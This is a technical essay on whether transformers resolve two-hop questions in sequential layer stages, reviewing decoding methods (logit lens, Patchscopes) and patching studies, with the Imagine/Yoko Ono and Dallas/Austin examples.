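# Two-Hop Questions and Layer Order in Transformers: Evidence for Compulsory Sequential Stages

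## Two-hop questions, transformer layers, and what "depth order matters" can mean

Answering a two-hop question requires chaining two facts, the second of which starts from the result of the first. Researchers use these questions to test whether large language models can combine facts they learned separately, and to study how they do so when they must answer without writing out any steps. Models often answer each half of a two-hop question correctly but get the whole question wrong. One proposed reason is the design of the transformer, the type of network used in nearly all of these models, which passes its input through a fixed stack of layers. Several studies report that the result of the first hop appears in earlier layers than the answer does, and that on some questions it appears too late for the second hop to use it.

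These findings may show something much weaker than that a model has to work through the hops in stages, one above the other. "Depth order matters" can mean at least four different things, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the next. Distinguishing them requires a worked example and a rough picture of the transformer.

### The Imagine example

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) ask models to complete the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The answer follows from two atomic facts, each a single stored triple of subject, relation and object: (Imagine, performer, John Lennon) and (John Lennon, spouse, Yoko Ono). Imagine is the source entity, e1. The first relation, r1, is "performer", and it leads to the bridge entity, e2, John Lennon. The second relation, r2, is "spouse", and it leads from Lennon to the answer, e3, Yoko Ono.

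The bridge entity, John Lennon, doesn't appear in the prompt, and the model can answer "Yoko Ono" without writing his name. If it still uses Lennon as an intermediate step, it does so inside the network, which researchers call latent reasoning. In a chain of thought, by contrast, the model first writes that John Lennon performed Imagine and then names his wife.

English puts the relation for the second hop before everything that belongs to the first, so two places in the prompt matter most. A model reads text as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model first has everything it needs to find Lennon at the last token of "Imagine", which Biran and colleagues label t1. It has to produce the answer at the last token of the prompt, "is", which they label t2.

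### From tokens to an answer

A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and each layer updates the vector at every token position. This running vector is called the residual stream. Each layer updates it in two steps. First, the attention sublayer brings in information from other positions. In ordinary language models, it can use information only from the current position and earlier ones. Then the MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer, a small neural network, processes each position separately. Both sublayers add their output to the residual stream, and either can help look up a stored fact. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

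Write x(i, l) for the vector at position i after layer l. Then, leaving out some rescaling,

x(i, l) = x(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

where a(i, l) is the attention output, which depends on x(1, l−1) up to x(i, l−1), and m(i, l) is the MLP output, which depends on x(i, l−1) + a(i, l). The important thing is the index l−1. A position at layer 10 can read other positions only as layer 9 left them. It cannot see what those positions are turning into at layer 10, let alone what they will hold at layer 20.

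If a representation of John Lennon forms at t1 in layer 9 of a 32-layer model, such as the smaller ones in the Biran study, the final position cannot use it until layer 10. There, the attention sublayer can retrieve it from t1, and the MLP can act on the result in the same layer. If the representation forms only in layer 25, the final position has seven layers for the rest of the computation.

The number of layers therefore limits the longest chain of dependent steps in a forward pass, which is one run through the network. Each vector depends on vectors from the layer below, at its own position or at others, so tracing the last vector's dependencies back through L layers reaches the raw input. More tokens do not lengthen this chain. A prompt of ten thousand tokens gives the model ten thousand parallel columns of computation, each still L layers high.

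A longer prompt adds a little depth if one counts single arithmetic operations as steps, because attention adds up contributions from many positions, and summing T numbers takes about log T rounds of pairwise addition. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) puts the total depth on the order of L(log T + log D), where L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens and D the dimension of the vectors. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) gives an approximate formula for the depth of the equivalent circuit. For vectors of 4,000 numbers, with an MLP four times as wide and attention heads of dimension 128, the formula gives 65 elementary steps per layer for a single token and 85 for a million tokens. The extra 20 steps are rounds of addition, which can't perform another lookup, such as finding someone's spouse. The same paper warns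 that "layer" is an informal notion that may be hard to apply to new architectures, though in existing open models the number of layers and the circuit depth are closely correlated.

A model that must answer immediately has to fit both hops into one forward pass. Writing out the intermediate step gets around this limit, because each token the model prints is fed into the first layer on the next pass. After printing "John Lennon", the model can use all of its layers again for the second hop.

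### The order that comes for free

If a model answers the Imagine question by finding Lennon and then looking up his wife, the representation of Lennon used in the second lookup must come from an earlier layer than that lookup, or from an earlier sublayer of the same layer. This follows from the equation above. So once a model has been shown to use the bridge entity, finding that the bridge entity precedes the answer only confirms an order that the transformer architecture already guarantees.

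A finding about layer order is informative only if it goes beyond what the architecture requires. It might show that the model forms the bridge entity, or that the two hops are ten layers apart when the architecture requires only one. It might also show that the same layers handle the first hop across questions, or that a late first hop causes the model to answer incorrectly. An untrained transformer follows the same equation but has none of these properties.

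The architecture fixes the order of the steps a model takes, but it doesn't force the model to take them. The question has a serial dependency, since working out who the performer's spouse is requires first working out who the performer is. But Biran and colleagues point out that a model could treat the two-hop query as a single relation, "spouse of the performer of", and extract the answer without recalling the bridge entity. This is plausible for a famous song, because the model's training data may well include sentences that connect Imagine directly with Ono. A shortcut is any route to the right answer that does not pass through the bridge entity.

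Some shortcuts are easier to detect than others. Before their experiments, Biran and colleagues gave each model two incomplete versions of every question. "The spouse of the performer is" leaves out the song, and a model that still answers "Yoko Ono" is probably guessing a popular name. "The spouse of Imagine is" leaves out the first relation, and a correct answer there points to a direct association between song and spouse. The researchers dropped every question on which either version produced the answer. For LLaMA 2 7B, one of Meta's open models, this left 70,625 of 82,020 questions. The filter is sensible, but a model that memorised the composed fact under the full phrase may fail on both incomplete prompts, because each breaks up the phrase, and so wrongly appear to be reasoning. Researchers use experiments with invented facts largely to rule out this kind of memorisation.

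### Four claims of rising strength

With that in place, the possible meanings of "depth order matters" come apart as follows.

1. Causal use: the answer depends causally on a representation of the bridge entity.
2. Layer order: the model resolves the bridge entity at earlier layers than the answer.
3. Fixed bands: each hop has its own band of layers, the same from question to question.
4. Compulsory stages: the model must complete the first hop before the second begins, and has no other route to the right answer.

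Someone who defends compulsory stages normally wants to defend the other three claims as well. But evidence for one claim does not necessarily support the others, so each needs its own test.

Showing that a model causally uses the bridge entity requires an intervention. Finding "John Lennon" in a hidden state (the vector at some position and layer) is not enough, because the song title may produce a representation of Lennon as a by-product while the model reaches the answer by another path. The usual test is activation patching, in which the experimenter replaces a hidden state with one from another run and observes the output. If the model uses the bridge entity, replacing a state that represents Lennon with one that represents Kurt Cobain should shift its answer from Yoko Ono towards Courtney Love. The claim fails if the model still answers "Yoko Ono" after the experimenter has overwritten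 or erased the bridge entity everywhere it occurs. One patch without effect may only mean that a second copy remains, because layers add to the residual stream without clearing it and attention copies information between positions.

Whether the bridge entity appears at an earlier layer than the answer depends on the method used to detect them. Biran and colleagues use Patchscopes, which inserts a hidden state into a second prompt that invites the model to describe an entity, and they check whom the model describes. They take the lowest layer that yields "John Lennon" as the layer that resolves the first hop. A body of correctly answered questions in which the answer becomes readable no later than the bridge entity would refute the claim that the bridge entity comes first. Such cases exist for longer chains. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) applies Patchscopes to three-hop questions that GPT-J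 answers correctly. At the last token, the final answer first becomes readable at layer 5 on average, and the two intermediate entities at about layers 10 and 11.

GPT-J cannot have used the intermediate entities before it had them, so either it reached those answers without them, or they were already present at a lower layer or another position in a form that Patchscopes missed. Readings in the expected order don't prove causal use either. Lennon might appear at layer 9 and Ono at layer 16 because two independent lookups ran in parallel and one took more layers, in which case the model didn't use Lennon to find Ono.

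The fixed-bands account, also known as the hop-aligned account, claims that each hop happens in the same range of layers across questions. A model might resolve the bridge entity at layer 5 and the answer at layer 10 on one question, and at layers 12 and 20 on another. Both questions respect layer order, but layer 10 does second-hop work on the first question and comes before the end of the first hop on the second, so the model has no fixed bands. The mean layers (8.5 and 15) hide this because a model with two separate bands could have the same means. The test is therefore how much the layers vary across questions, and the account fails if the layers that do the first hop on some questions do the second hop on many others.

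*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a pattern that the hop-aligned account predicts. It uses the logit lens, a simpler decoding method that converts a hidden state directly into token probabilities. Above layer 5 of the model studied, at the position of the second relation, the probability of the relation word starts to fall and that of the final answer starts to rise. This is suggestive, but the paper says only that the upper layers "may start" performing the second hop. The result also comes from a single model, so it doesn't show whether other models have a similar transition.

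Fixed bands of layers would matter because where a fact is stored could affect whether a hop can use it. Biran and colleagues start from the hypothesis that a two-hop question activates the same kind of knowledge extraction twice. If the two extractions happen in different layers, both groups of layers must be able to extract knowledge. A second hop that starts above the lower layers can't use a fact that the model can look up only in those layers.

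The claim that the stages are compulsory is the strongest and the easiest to refute, because one question that the model answers correctly without completing the first hop is a counterexample. Read literally, the claim is almost certainly false of any large model, since every such model has memorised some composed facts. A version worth testing has to specify which questions it covers. The natural choice is questions whose two facts never occurred together in training, so the model could not have memorised the composed answer.

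Even this restricted claim is hard to support by experiment, because doing so requires showing that something does not exist. Interventions can block only the routes that the experimenter has thought of. Failures caused by a late first hop indicate that the model had no working alternative on those questions, but they do not show how it answered other questions correctly. Mathematical proofs can exclude every route at once, but only for whole classes of problems and networks.

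### Mechanisms, stages and cascades

Claims about fixed bands and compulsory stages describe how a process is organised from beginning to end, and philosophers of science have a vocabulary for such claims. The "new mechanists" hold that biologists explain many phenomena by describing the mechanisms behind them. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking About Mechanisms*, define mechanisms as entities and activities organised so as to be "productive of regular changes from start or set-up to finish or termination conditions". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* lists this among the three most cited characterisations.

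The definition emphasizes how each stage produces the next. Machamer and colleagues argue that when a diagram shows a mechanism as A → B → C, the explanation lies in the arrows. Each arrow stands for an activity, and an arrow that nobody can spell out is a gap in the explanation. Imagine → John Lennon → Yoko Ono is such a diagram. Decoding hidden states can identify the names, but interventions are needed to show that the network uses each one to produce the next. The definition is also weaker than a claim that the stages are compulsory. On this view, a mechanism is regular if it works in the same way always or for the most part, so a second mechanism could produce the same result. Even if researchers explained every arrow in a model's two-hop mechanism, the model could still have a shortcut from Imagine to Yoko Ono.

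Experimental psychologists had long debated whether one step must finish before the next begins, using reaction times as evidence. In the nineteenth century, F. C. Donders assumed that mental processes occur in strict succession, and estimated the duration of a process by subtracting the time for a task without it from the time for a task with it. Sternberg's *The discovery of processing stages* (1969) replaced subtraction with the additive-factor method. If stage A has to end before stage B starts, the reaction time includes the sum of their durations. An experimenter can then vary one factor that slows only A, such as a blurred stimulus, and another that slows only B, such as an unfamiliar response. If the blur adds 30 milliseconds and the unfamiliar response adds 50, the two together should add 80. Additive effects point to separate stages, while an interaction suggests that both factors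 act on the same stage.

Ten years later McClelland proposed the cascade model, in which all components operate continuously and pass information on as it becomes available, so a later process starts on the earlier one's partial output. Such a system should also show additive effects when two factors change the rates of two different processes, even though it lacks the stages that additivity had seemed to indicate. Sternberg (2013), in *The meaning of additive reaction-time effects*, maintains that additivity supports a stage model but does not imply it. He adds that the rival models weaken the case that the processes run one after another, but not the case that there are distinct processes.

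The same mistake is easy to make about transformers. A transformer's equation allows a layer to use information from the layers below before they have identified a single entity. Suppose that by layer 6 the state at t1 has narrowed the performer down to a handful of British singers. Layer 7 can pass this information to the final position, where the wives of several singers gain a little probability before the state at t1 has singled out Lennon. Lennon would still become readable at a lower layer than Ono, and overwriting him would still change the answer. Causal use and layer order would both hold, and so could fixed bands, if the bands overlapped only slightly. But the second hop would have begun before the first was finished, so there would be no compulsory stage in the sense defined above.

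Distinguishing a cascade from discrete stages requires looking at half-formed bridge entities. In a cascade, the probability of the answer changes with partial evidence about the performer, whereas with discrete stages it stays flat until the performer is fixed and then rises. Meyer, Osman and colleagues (1988), in *Modern Mental Chronometry*, list partial output before completion among the key open issues of their field, and observe that its conclusions typically rest on two measured variables, reaction time and accuracy. Language model researchers are better placed than the psychologists were, because they can read and overwrite every intermediate vector in a transformer with public weights.

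Sternberg's (2001) *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures* describes a stage of mental processing as a function carried out during a stretch of time, which need not have its own machinery. A flowchart with two boxes may describe a single circuit that feeds its output back into its input. When someone reads a smudged word, for instance, the same processor may produce a first interpretation and then a revised one. An ordinary transformer cannot reuse a layer this way within a forward pass. Each layer runs once, so the layer number marks both when a step happens and which machinery performs it. A second hop that begins at layer 25 therefore cannot go back to a fact stored at layer 9. If the second hop fails, the reason may be that the hops had to come in sequence, or only that the fact was stored in a layer that had already run. Running the same layers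 a second time can distinguish these explanations, because the hops stay in sequence but the fact becomes available again.

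## Reading hidden states: at which layers the bridge entity and the answer appear

To find the layer at which a model identifies John Lennon as the performer of Imagine, researchers have to translate a vector of several thousand numbers into a name. Studies of two-hop questions mostly use the logit lens or Patchscopes, which can give very different results for the same model. In LLaMA 2 7B, which has 32 layers, the logit lens shows the clearest signs of the bridge entity in the last layer, while Patchscopes first detects it around layer 9.

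### Turning a vector into words

A transformer chooses its next token by taking the vector that leaves the last layer, normalising it, and multiplying it by the unembedding matrix W_U, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same operation to a vector from a lower layer:

p(i, l) = softmax(W_U · norm(x(i, l)))

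Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes this as equivalent to finding which token the model would produce if every layer above l contributed nothing. To look for the bridge entity in the Imagine question, a researcher reads the probability of "John" from the state at t1, the last token of "Imagine".

The method takes little compute and needs no training, but it measures the probability of "John", which begins the names of many people besides Lennon. The model applies W_U only to its last layer, so a lower layer may also represent Lennon in a form that W_U does not turn into "John". *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) calls this problem representational drift and finds the logit lens unreliable. On models such as BLOOM and GPT Neo, the lens fails to produce plausible predictions at all. A low probability at layer 9 may therefore mean that the model has not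 yet identified Lennon, or only that the lens can't decode how that layer represents him.

Patchscopes uses a language model, usually the same one, as the translator. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, describe a procedure that works like this for entities:

1. Run the model on the question and save the hidden state at one position and layer.
2. Start a second run on a prompt that lists some names with short descriptions (Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio, Samsung) and ends with a bare "x".
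3. At a chosen layer of the second run, replace the state of "x" with the saved state.
4. Let the second run continue, and read the text it generates.

If the text describes John Lennon, the researcher concludes that the saved state encodes him. The logit lens is a special case in which the researcher inserts the state after the last layer of the second run, so no layers process it further.

The extra layers make early states much easier to read. Ghandeharioun and colleagues applied the method to the phrase "Diana, Princess of Wales" in Vicuna 13B, a chat model built on LLaMA. The model identified the entity over several layers, as it incorporated more of the name. At layers 1 and 2, the state at the last token produced a description of a country in the United Kingdom. At layer 4 it produced a royal title, at layer 5 the title of the Prince of Wales's wife, and at layer 6 Diana herself.

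Reporting the first layer at which a name can be read from the hidden state reduces this gradual process to one number. Shalev, Feder and Goldstein (2024), in *Distributional reasoning in LLMs*, report that the middle layers represent a set of potential intermediate answers in multi-hop questions. A first-appearance measure misses such partial results, so it can't be used to distinguish discrete stages from a cascade.

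### Early evidence for the first hop

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) used the logit lens to measure bridge-entity recall. They built 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types from Wikidata and ran them through LLaMA 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. In the prompt "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. The recall score is the log probability that the logit lens gives to the first token of his name when it reads the hidden state at the last token of "the singer of 'Superstition'".

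A single score means little, so Yang and colleagues compared pairs of prompts. They changed the song, for example to "Thriller", or changed the relation from "the singer of" to "a plagiarist of". They then checked whether Stevie Wonder scored higher with the original prompt, which would happen half the time by chance. In the 7B model, this happened on up to 71% of prompts when they changed the song and up to 63% when they changed the relation. In the 70B model, these maximums were 78% and 76%.

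For the second hop, they nudged the hidden state in the direction that raises the recall score most steeply, then checked whether the model's output moved closer to its output for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". It did on at most 64% of prompts in the 7B model, 65% in the 13B model and 61% in the 70B model, compared with 50% in a randomly initialised network. The evidence for the second hop was weaker, and larger models did no better. The test measures only the direction of the change, so a tiny improvement counts as much as a large one.

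Both tests passed on up to 46% of prompts in the 7B model when the song changed. Yang and colleagues compare this with a 25% baseline, the rate for two coin flips. But two independent tests that pass 71% and 64% of the time would both pass on about 45% of prompts. This comparison is rough because the peaks can fall in different layers, but it suggests that the joint rate adds little to the separate ones. The evidence is stronger for some question types than the pooled results show. In the 70B model, 12 of the 52 types passed both tests on more than 64% of prompts, the rate expected if each test passed independently 80% of the time.

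The study provides little evidence about layer order. When the song changed, the recall signal in the 7B model grew with depth and peaked in the last layer. No attention sublayer remains after that layer to carry the signal to the final position, so the logit lens detects the bridge entity best where it cannot affect the answer.

### The average layer of each hop

Biran and colleagues used Patchscopes to locate both hops. After the shortcut filters, more than 70,000 of their Wikidata questions remained for each of six models. For each model, they drew a correct group, in which the model gets both the whole question and the first hop right, and a failure group, in which it gets each hop right separately but the whole question wrong. To balance the types of bridge entity, they sampled up to 100 correct questions and 50 failures per type, which gave groups of 172 to 656 questions.

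They took the state at t1 from every layer, inserted it into every layer of the second run, and generated three texts each time. A layer counted as encoding the bridge entity if any text generated from its state named that entity. They then did the same at t2, the last token of the prompt, for both the bridge entity and the answer. The table gives the mean of the lowest layer that met this criterion.

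| Model (number of layers) | Bridge entity at t1, correct | Bridge entity at t1, failures | Answer at t2, correct | Answer at t2, failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B (32) | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 | 17.5 |
| LLaMA 2 13B (40) | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 | 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B (32) | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 17.2 |
| LLaMA 3 70B (80) | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 | 35.9 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 | 13.6 |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 | 17.2 |

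In every model, the bridge entity becomes readable at t1 in an earlier layer than the answer does at t2. On correct questions, the gap ranges from 3.6 layers in LLaMA 3 70B to 9.2 in LLaMA 2 13B. This is the best decoding evidence for layer order, and the gaps are wider than the architecture requires.

The order is less clear at t2, where the bridge entity can sometimes be decoded too. Biran and colleagues propose that information about Lennon travels from t1 to t2, where the model uses it to reach Ono. If t2 first held a decodable representation of Lennon, he should appear there at an earlier layer than Ono. But in three of the six models, the answer appears before the bridge entity on average on correctly answered questions. In LLaMA 3 70B, for example, the average layer at t2 is 30.7 for the answer and 35.2 for the bridge entity. This doesn't refute the proposal, because t2 could use the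 information from t1 without ever holding a representation of Lennon that Patchscopes can decode. The two averages also cover different questions, since each includes only the cases in which decoding worked.

Those exclusions are large, since Patchscopes found the bridge entity at t1 on only 46% to 75% of correct questions, depending on the model. In LLaMA 3 8B, it found no bridge entity at t1 in any layer for more than half of the correct answers. In some of these cases the model may have used a shortcut that the filters didn't catch, and in others Patchscopes may have missed the entity.

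The figures also depend heavily on the decoding method. Biran and colleagues projected each MLP sublayer's update onto the vocabulary, much as the logit lens does with whole states, and looked for the first update at t2 whose top-ranked token was the model's prediction. On questions LLaMA 3 70B answered correctly, this update came at layer 68.0 on average, about 37 layers after Patchscopes could decode the answer. The two figures needn't agree, since one comes from updates and the other from states, but it is hard to treat either as the layer where the second hop takes place.

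### How much "too late" rests on these averages

In four of the six models, the bridge entity appears later in failures than in correct answers, as the "too late" explanation predicts, though the delay in LLaMA 2 7B is only 0.2 layers. In the other two, LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, it appears slightly earlier in failures. The largest difference, 3 layers, is in LLaMA 3 8B. This difference is based on the 46% of questions in each group for which decoding worked, roughly 170 per group. Biran and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these differences.

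The groups may also differ in ways that affect the averages. Correctly answered questions had to pass a test of the first hop only, while failures had to pass tests of both hops. The different sampling limits could change the mix of entity types. If models identify universities at later layers than they identify singers, a group with more universities will have a later average even if late identification is unrelated to failure.

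Even LLaMA 3 8B doesn't seem to run out of layers. When it fails, the bridge entity appears at layer 11.9 on average, with about 20 layers left. On correct questions, the answer appears only 4.6 layers after the bridge entity. If a late first hop is the problem, the more likely reason is that the remaining layers can't look up the second fact, the explanation Biran and colleagues favour. The decoding averages can't test this explanation because they don't measure what the upper layers can retrieve. The case that the first hop happens too late therefore depends mainly on back-patching, which returns a state to the lower layers.

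### Answers that appear before the bridge entity

*Layer-Order Inversion* extends the method to longer chains and reports that the order can reverse. It tests two models, Llama 3 8B and the open 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, on MQuAKE, a set of two- to four-hop questions with labelled intermediate entities. The main analysis covers questions for which the model correctly answers both the full question and each single hop. The paper takes its Patchscopes set-up from Biran and colleagues and reads hidden states at the last token of the subject, which corresponds to t1, and at the last token of the question.

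| Model | Hops | Correct questions | First bridge entity, at the subject | Answer, at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 2 | 233 | 4.35 | 8.38 |
| GPT-J | 3 | 133 | 3.60 | 5.05 |
| GPT-J | 4 | 42 | 5.37 | 9.47 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 609 | 4.61 | 10.11 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 330 | 4.08 | 4.64 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 275 | 5.61 | 4.24 |

The paper reports that on two-hop questions, the bridge entity becomes readable before the answer on average. On four-hop questions in Llama 3 8B, however, the answer becomes readable at layer 4.24 and the first bridge entity only at layer 5.61. If these readings are accurate, a model that resolved the four hops in sequence could not produce this order.

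The reversal is less general than its name suggests. The answer appears before the first bridge entity at the subject in only one of the table's six rows. On three-hop questions, the answer appears after the first bridge entity but before the second, by 0.2 layers in GPT-J and 2.8 in Llama 3 8B. On four-hop questions in GPT-J, the answer at the last token appears later than all three bridge entities at the subject. It precedes the bridge entities only when they are also read at the last token, where the answer appears at layer 9.47 and the bridge entities at layers 10.27 to 13.00. GPT-J's four-hop row covers at most 42 questions, and fewer wherever decoding failed.

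Because averages can obscure the order on individual questions, the paper also counts inversions in Llama 3 8B, meaning questions on which the answer becomes readable at a strictly earlier layer than the first bridge entity. Among questions on which both are readable, inversions occur on 37.2% of two-hop questions, 46.0% of three-hop questions and 69.8% of four-hop questions. The four-hop figure comes from 116 questions and has a 95% confidence interval of 61.0% to 77.4%. If the first readable layers of the two entities were independent draws from the same distribution, the answer would come first slightly less than half the time, allowing for ties. The four-hop rate is well above that, so this kind of random variation can't explain it.

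On two-hop questions, the bridge entity appears on average more than five layers before the answer, but more than a third of the individual questions show the opposite order. Either the usual order is only a tendency, or the measurements are too noisy to establish the order on a single question.

There are good reasons to suspect noise. A first-layer figure is a minimum over many attempts, so one false hit at a low layer is enough to set it. In a 32-layer model, Biran and colleagues' procedure generates 96 texts for every state. Suppose a random text has a one in a thousand chance of mentioning the right entity. The five lowest layers produce 480 texts, and if they are independent, the chance of at least one false hit is about 38%. A random text is much more likely to mention the United States than John Lennon. *Layer-Order Inversion* acknowledges that shallow layers produce random outputs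 that often name common entities such as countries and cities. These entities can be answers as well as intermediate steps, and if they are the answers to longer questions more often than to shorter ones, noise would produce more inversions on longer chains.

The paper tries to remove this noise by discarding the 90% of generated texts that least resemble the question. Ranking all texts across the dataset together shrinks the four-hop gap in Llama 3 8B from 1.37 layers to 0.17 (the answer at 5.76, the first bridge entity at 5.93). Ranking the texts for each question separately shrinks it to 0.78. The answer still appears before the first bridge entity under both filters, but the gap depends too much on how the noise is handled to be a precise measurement of when anything happens.

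Shortcuts could also produce genuine inversions. *Layer-Order Inversion* sorts its questions only by whether the model answers them and their parts correctly, without the shortcut filters that Biran and colleagues used. If the model memorised the answer to a long question, or guessed a common answer, that answer could appear before any bridge entity. Such cases would not show how the model handles questions it has to work out.

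### Noise interventions and the recall-and-extract account

To find out whether these early states affect the answer, *Layer-Order Inversion* adds an intervention. The model first runs normally on a question. It then runs again with random noise added to the vector for the subject, which damages everything that depends on the subject. In a third run, the model again processes the clean question, but the experimenters replace the activation at one position and layer with its counterpart from the noisy run. The effect is the drop in the probability of the correct answer:

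effect(i, l) = P_clean(answer) − P_patched(answer)

The paper's experiment damages one state in a clean run because this leaves the earlier computation intact. The more common version restores clean states to a damaged run.

In GPT-J, damaging the lower layers at the last few tokens reduced the answer's probability more than damaging them at the subject did, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3 8B, damage at the last tokens had much less effect than damage at the subject. Disturbing the upper attention sublayers at the last token also had a clear effect, which again grew with the number of hops.

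These results don't match the decoding results very well. The four-hop answer appears before the first bridge entity only in Llama 3 8B, where the early states at the last tokens have little influence. Those states matter more in GPT-J, but its four-hop answer appears about four layers after the first bridge entity. So the evidence that the early answer contributes to the output is weakest in the model with the clearest inversion. Replacing a whole activation also disturbs everything else stored in it, including the relation and the type of answer the question calls for. A large effect therefore shows that the output depends on something in that activation, which may not be the answer decoded with Patchscopes.

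*Layer-Order Inversion* explains its findings with what it calls a probabilistic recall-and-extract framework. Lower MLP sublayers recall a broad range of facts that fit the context, and upper attention sublayers then extract the relevant ones. Recall runs "vertically" when successive layers at the subject retrieve entities further along the chain. It runs "horizontally" when later tokens use the accumulated context to retrieve the answer directly, before the model has resolved every bridge entity. The paper compares this early recall at the last token to an intuition that can bias the final choice. Several routes then contribute to the probability of the answer:

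P(answer) ≈ P(hop route) × P(hop 1) × … × P(hop n) + P(direct route) × P(answer | direct route) + other routes

Here P(hop i) is the probability of getting the next entity from the previous one. The direct route might matter more on longer questions, as an example with invented numbers shows. In this example, the model takes the hop route with probability 0.7 and the direct route with probability 0.3. Each hop succeeds 70% of the time, and the direct route gives the right answer half the time. On a two-hop question, the hop route contributes 0.34 to the probability of a correct answer and the direct route contributes 0.15. On a four-hop question, the hop route contributes only 0.17, while the direct route still contributes 0.15 if it works equally well.

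On this view, the hop-aligned pattern is just the most likely route on short questions. When a model answers each hop correctly on its own but misses the full question, entities further along the chain are less often readable in the lower layers, and the correct answer often fails to dominate at the last token in the upper layers. The framework attributes these failures to weak recall and weak extraction rather than to a bridge entity that appears too late.

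The account explains shortcuts and allows the bridge entity and the answer to appear in either order. But it would fit almost any order, because the experiments don't measure how likely each route is on a given question. A stricter test would be to predict, before any decoding, which questions a model answers directly, and then check whether the bridge entity is necessary only on the others.

### Decodable but not necessarily used

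All the Patchscopes results share a problem, which is that the second run's own layers can keep computing with the inserted state. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that this computation can add information, and one of their experiments is designed to use it. They insert a state from "the company that created Visual Basic Script" into the prompt "The current CEO of", so that the second run can supply Microsoft's chief executive. For half of 46 such questions, at least one combination of layers gave the right answer, compared with about 20% when the model answered normally.

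The same thing could happen by accident in the Imagine question. The state at t1 in layer 9 might encode only that the question is about the performer of Imagine. The second run could then look up John Lennon itself, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the original run had identified him by layer 9, when it did so later or not at all.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, show that this is a realistic concern. They tested Patchscopes on six kinds of simple fact, such as a country's currency, using Llama 3.1 8B for both runs. Patchscopes gave the right answer 38% of the time on average, while the same model was right 64% of the time when given the original text and the question but no hidden state. They also trained separate models to reconstruct the input text from a single hidden state, and answering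 from these imperfect reconstructions matched Patchscopes on about half of the tasks. A correct description therefore doesn't show that the original run had retrieved the fact, because the state may only have identified the subject.

Li and colleagues also tested models with different knowledge, and found that the descriptions often reflected the second model's knowledge. This is less of a problem for the two-hop studies, which use the same model for both runs. Any fact in the output is therefore one the model has stored, but it is uncertain which run retrieved it.

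Counting a success at any layer of the second run also makes decoding look more reliable. With that rule, Patchscopes scored between 21% and 73% on the six tasks in Llama 3.1 8B. When Li and colleagues took states only from layer 15 and inserted them only into the first layer, the scores fell to between 4% and 22%. Because they restricted the source layer too, the counting rule can't explain the whole drop.

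On questions that the models tested by Biran and colleagues got wrong, Patchscopes still found the correct answer at t2 in 33% to 65% of cases. Either the original run had already computed the answer, such as Yoko Ono, and later layers did not use it, or the second run finished computing it. In both cases, a researcher cannot infer from a readable answer that the model used it.

### Which claim survives

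Layer order is the best supported of the four claims, though only in a limited form. On two-hop questions, in all seven models in the two Patchscopes studies, the bridge entity appears at the subject in an earlier layer, on average, than the answer does at the last token. This order holds across two datasets and several model families, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one prompt format. But these are averages, with many exceptions among individual cases in Llama 3 8B, and the four-hop results give no reason to extend the pattern to longer chains.

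Biran and colleagues' charts for LLaMA 2 13B offer some support for fixed bands, since the bridge entity becomes readable at t1 almost exclusively in the early layers. In LLaMA 3 70B, however, the two averages are less than four layers apart in a model of 80 layers, so the first-hop and second-hop bands could hardly be separate unless both were very narrow.

There is only modest evidence so far that models causally use the bridge entity. It comes from the small nudges of Yang and colleagues and from the noise interventions, neither of which isolates the bridge entity. Decoding does not support the claim that the stages are compulsory. Models sometimes answer correctly when no bridge entity is readable, and sometimes the answer becomes readable before the bridge entity does. Both results would be expected if models had other routes to the answer, though only an intervention could confirm that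 they do.

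## Changing hidden states in pretrained models: does the second hop wait for the first?

Activation patching can test whether a model uses what decoding finds, but its results can be ambiguous. Suppose a researcher saves the layer 12 state at the end of a Nirvana song title and uses it to overwrite the layer 12 state at t1 in the Imagine question. If the model now answers "Courtney Love", the higher layers must have used something in that state.

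The switch to Courtney Love could come from the song rather than the performer, because the saved state also contains the title of the Nirvana song. A model with a shortcut from song to spouse would make the same switch. To show that the model uses the bridge entity (the performer), an experiment has to change it and keep the source entity (the song) the same.

### Swapping Texas for California

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues come closest to this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model Anthropic released in October 2024, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". They worked with features, directions in the model's activity that often correspond to recognisable concepts, rather than swapping whole states. To find these features, they trained a replacement model in which 30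 million features replace the neurons of the MLP sublayers. On the Dallas prompt, one group of features represents Dallas, another represents Texas, and a third promotes naming a capital. They traced how these groups influence one another and found a chain from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin.

This chain describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. They then replaced Dallas with Oakland in the prompt to find the features that represented California. When they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

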